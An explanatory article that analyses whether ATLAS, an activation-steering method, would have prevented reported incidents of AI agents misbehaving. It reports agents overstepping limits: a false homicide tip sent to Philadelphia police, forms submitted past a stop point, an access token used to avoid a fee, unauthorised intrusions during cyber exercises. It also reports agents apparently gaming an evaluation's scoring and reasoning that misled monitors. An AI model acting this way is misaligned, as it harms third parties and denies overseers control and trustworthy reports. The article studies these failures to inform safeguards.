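Steering can change more than its designers intend. When Lu and colleagues pushed models slightly away from the Assistant end of the axis, the models became more willing to adopt other identities. Qwen3 32B, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose, and strong enough ones reduced output quality. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies less common but slightly increased refusals in some models.

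Depending on the settings, activation capping either lowered scores on the four benchmarks of general ability or raised them slightly. A setting that is safe for one model, task or language therefore needs retesting on another, especially since the same steering can help with some inputs and harm others.

The ATLAS paper's five benchmarks cover memory, tool use, permissions and robot control. None of them measures general knowledge or mathematics, or checks whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests. ATLAS's adjustments are small, but they could still have side effects, as the losses from incomplete versions of its steering suggest. Pramanik and colleagues say that ATLAS does not replace fact-checking or safety controls. To check for side effects, an operator could run the benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used and a set of harmful requests, with steering on and off.

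### Which method suits whom?

Strict tool limits are the best starting point for everyone, because they work even when an agent has already drifted. The choice of further methods depends mainly on access to the model:

| | Start with | Consider adding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | Tool limits, tested reminders and a record of current facts | Checks on each message, and monitoring of logs for unusual sessions | No access to hidden states, which rules out ATLAS, activation capping and the other internal methods |
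| User of an open-weight model | The same outside methods | A detector for planted instructions if agents read outside documents, and ATLAS if it beats the same team with steering off | Each model needs its own layers, thresholds and tests for side effects |
| Developer of a model | Training and safety tests, with tool limits in the agent software | Activation capping for drift in character, and hidden-state detectors that customers can switch on | Settings have to work across many languages, roles and tasks |

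## Would ATLAS have prevented the incidents the announcement cites?

ATLAS probably would not have prevented these incidents. Pramanik and colleagues designed it for agents that lose track of their task, role or facts, but the models in these incidents mostly seem to have been doing what their operators asked. Nobody has tested ATLAS on such cases, so we infer its likely effect below from the published method.

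### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a murder listed there. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. Their system had marked it as spam, and no investigator had received it.

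Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions also barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or submitting "anything destructive". They did not forbid submitting forms, and filling in the form is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, which fits the rule about personal data and suggests that it had not lost track of its instructions.

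Anthropic similarly thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view.

A false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive. If so, the model exceeded its permissions, which fits Pramanik and colleagues' definition of role drift. But the problem would then be how the model interpreted "destructive", not that it forgot the rule. An anchor computed from the same instructions would contain the same vague word.

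### Forms and data on government websites

The University of Florida doesn't say which government websites it means. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed such cases by the time of the announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several, including some on the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

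In one test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Claude broke a clear limit, apparently because it misjudged which step was last rather than because it forgot the limit.

This mistake isn't state staleness either, because the model's belief about the website was wrong from the start. ATLAS might even have reinforced that belief. It doesn't check whether messages are correct, so if the agent had written in a message that a confirmation page would follow, ATLAS could have added a direction for that belief to the state anchor.

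In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project and avoided a state agency's fee for database access by using an access token it had found through the agency's public dashboard, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits this description poorly, because nothing had blocked the model's task.

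### Three kinds of failure

An agent that has lost its task needs a different remedy from one that pursues its task too hard or has a badly written task:

| Failure | Example | Likely effect of a stronger task anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its task | Jha's doctor starts to act like a race car driver | Helps, if ATLAS works as intended |
| The agent pursues its task by forbidden means | Claude Mythos 5 gets data without paying the fee | None, or makes it worse |
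| The agent follows a task that its operator should have set differently | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip as an example task | None, or makes it worse |

An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut is still working on its task, so its hidden states are probably close to the task anchor. A drift detector based on alignment with that anchor would not flag the shortcut, and steering would strengthen the task directions. That could make the agent less likely to stop when the permitted route is blocked.

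In Cao and colleagues' study of authorization drift, models that completed more tasks generally exceeded their permissions more often. This gives some reason for concern, but the study compared different models, so it doesn't show that focusing one model more strongly on its task would have the same effect.

When a task is badly set, the problem is in the text ATLAS uses to compute its anchors. In the Philadelphia case, the task anchor would have represented performing example tasks on web pages, which is what the model did. Steering towards that anchor would not have kept the model away from the form.

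Agents can also stay on task for a long time and still cause serious harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left one open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that their reasoning was biased, as they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

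In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This incident is harder to classify because the agents may have been pursuing their task by forbidden means, or may have replaced it with the aim of scoring well. ATLAS could correct the second problem only if its task anchor distinguished solving the exercise from scoring well.

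### Could a role anchor help?

ATLAS also has a role anchor, and an operator could include limits in the role description. The ALARA result suggests this could help, since agents with ATLAS exceeded their permissions less often than those in any competing system. But that comparison tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the role anchor, or even the steering, contributed.

Anthropic's assessment offers some indirect support. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But clearer signs that its environment was real hardly changed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Although these experiments changed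 the text that the models read rather than their hidden states, they suggest that some models would stay within a limit if something kept it prominent.

The way ATLAS combines its three anchors could give an agent's goal more support than a limit on its actions. Steering gives a direction common to all three anchors three times as much support as one found only in the role anchor. In a form-filling job, the role description, task description and shared facts would probably all mention filling in forms, while only the role description might say where to stop. An operator could reduce this imbalance by stating the limit in all three texts.

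The wording of the instruction also matters, because a prohibition could add directions associated with the forbidden action to the anchor. A positive instruction, such as "leave the completed form open for a person to review", might be safer than "do not submit the form".

Neither change would have helped in Philadelphia unless someone had foreseen the problem. An operator who had thought of police tip forms could have written a rule against submitting them, though a plain instruction might have been enough. Software that blocked the agent from submitting any form would have been more reliable than either.

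Cao and colleagues' tasks would be a good test of these ideas, because each has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. Researchers could run an open-weight model on them with no steering, with only a task anchor, and with all three anchors, both with and without limits in the role description. If steering raised both the completion rate and the rate of overstepping, it would be making the problem of persistence worse.

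### Can a team be unsafe if every agent keeps to its role?

Yes, because a problem can fall outside every agent's responsibilities. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software projects to single Claude agents and to teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers). In one project, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

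The researchers chose goals that no program could meet at the same time. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. By our calculation, catching 27 of them would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even if the program treated nobody else. The result therefore showed which goal the agents had favoured.

Teams usually did worse on safety, but the difference varied greatly between models and projects. In the second project, they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. This table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below those of single agents:

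| Model | Sepsis: share of cases caught | News: share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12–17 points lower |

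To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. In the sepsis project, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to notice that it was missing patients. When they noticed, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help in an emergency.

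Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis project. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. This is a statistical association, so it can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. The association was also weaker in the news project, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Claude Opus 4.7.

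Role consistency, the ATLAS paper's measure of whether agents stay within their authority, would not detect this failure. A programmer agent would count as consistent if it finished its own module and ignored a dangerous result elsewhere, but as having drifted if it repaired another agent's module without permission. A stronger role anchor might therefore make a team less safe if the team's role descriptions leave nobody responsible for the whole system.

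In the study's most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for all the agents and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis project, this raised the safety score 32 points above the ordinary team's. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The Monitor and Safety-Checker in the ATLAS teams resemble those reviewers more than the safety lead, because their job is to check other agents' work, not to repair it.

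ATLAS could help a team organised this way. The safety lead's role anchor would represent its responsibility for the whole system, so repairing another agent's module would no longer count as drift. Every agent's task anchor could also include the safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so anyone testing ATLAS would first have to check whether teams of open-weight models have the same problem.

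### What safeguards would still be necessary?

Pramanik and colleagues say that ATLAS does not guarantee safety and that operators still need access controls, logging and human oversight.

The Philadelphia case shows why logging and oversight matter. Anthropic found the false tip during a review of old test transcripts on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. According to Novaknown, Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Regular checks of what the agent submitted could have revealed the tip sooner, whether or not the agent had drifted.

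Anthropic responded largely with controls outside the model. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also built software that blocked all the cases in the company's report when tested on them. The company is also changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

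Reading hidden states could still strengthen these controls. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activations weakly suggested that what the model wrote did not always match its internal state. A detector that used hidden states might be harder to mislead, but the published version of ATLAS does not have one.

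Anthropic could build one for Claude or apply a method like ATLAS, but companies that run their own agents on Claude could use it only if Anthropic offered it as part of its service.
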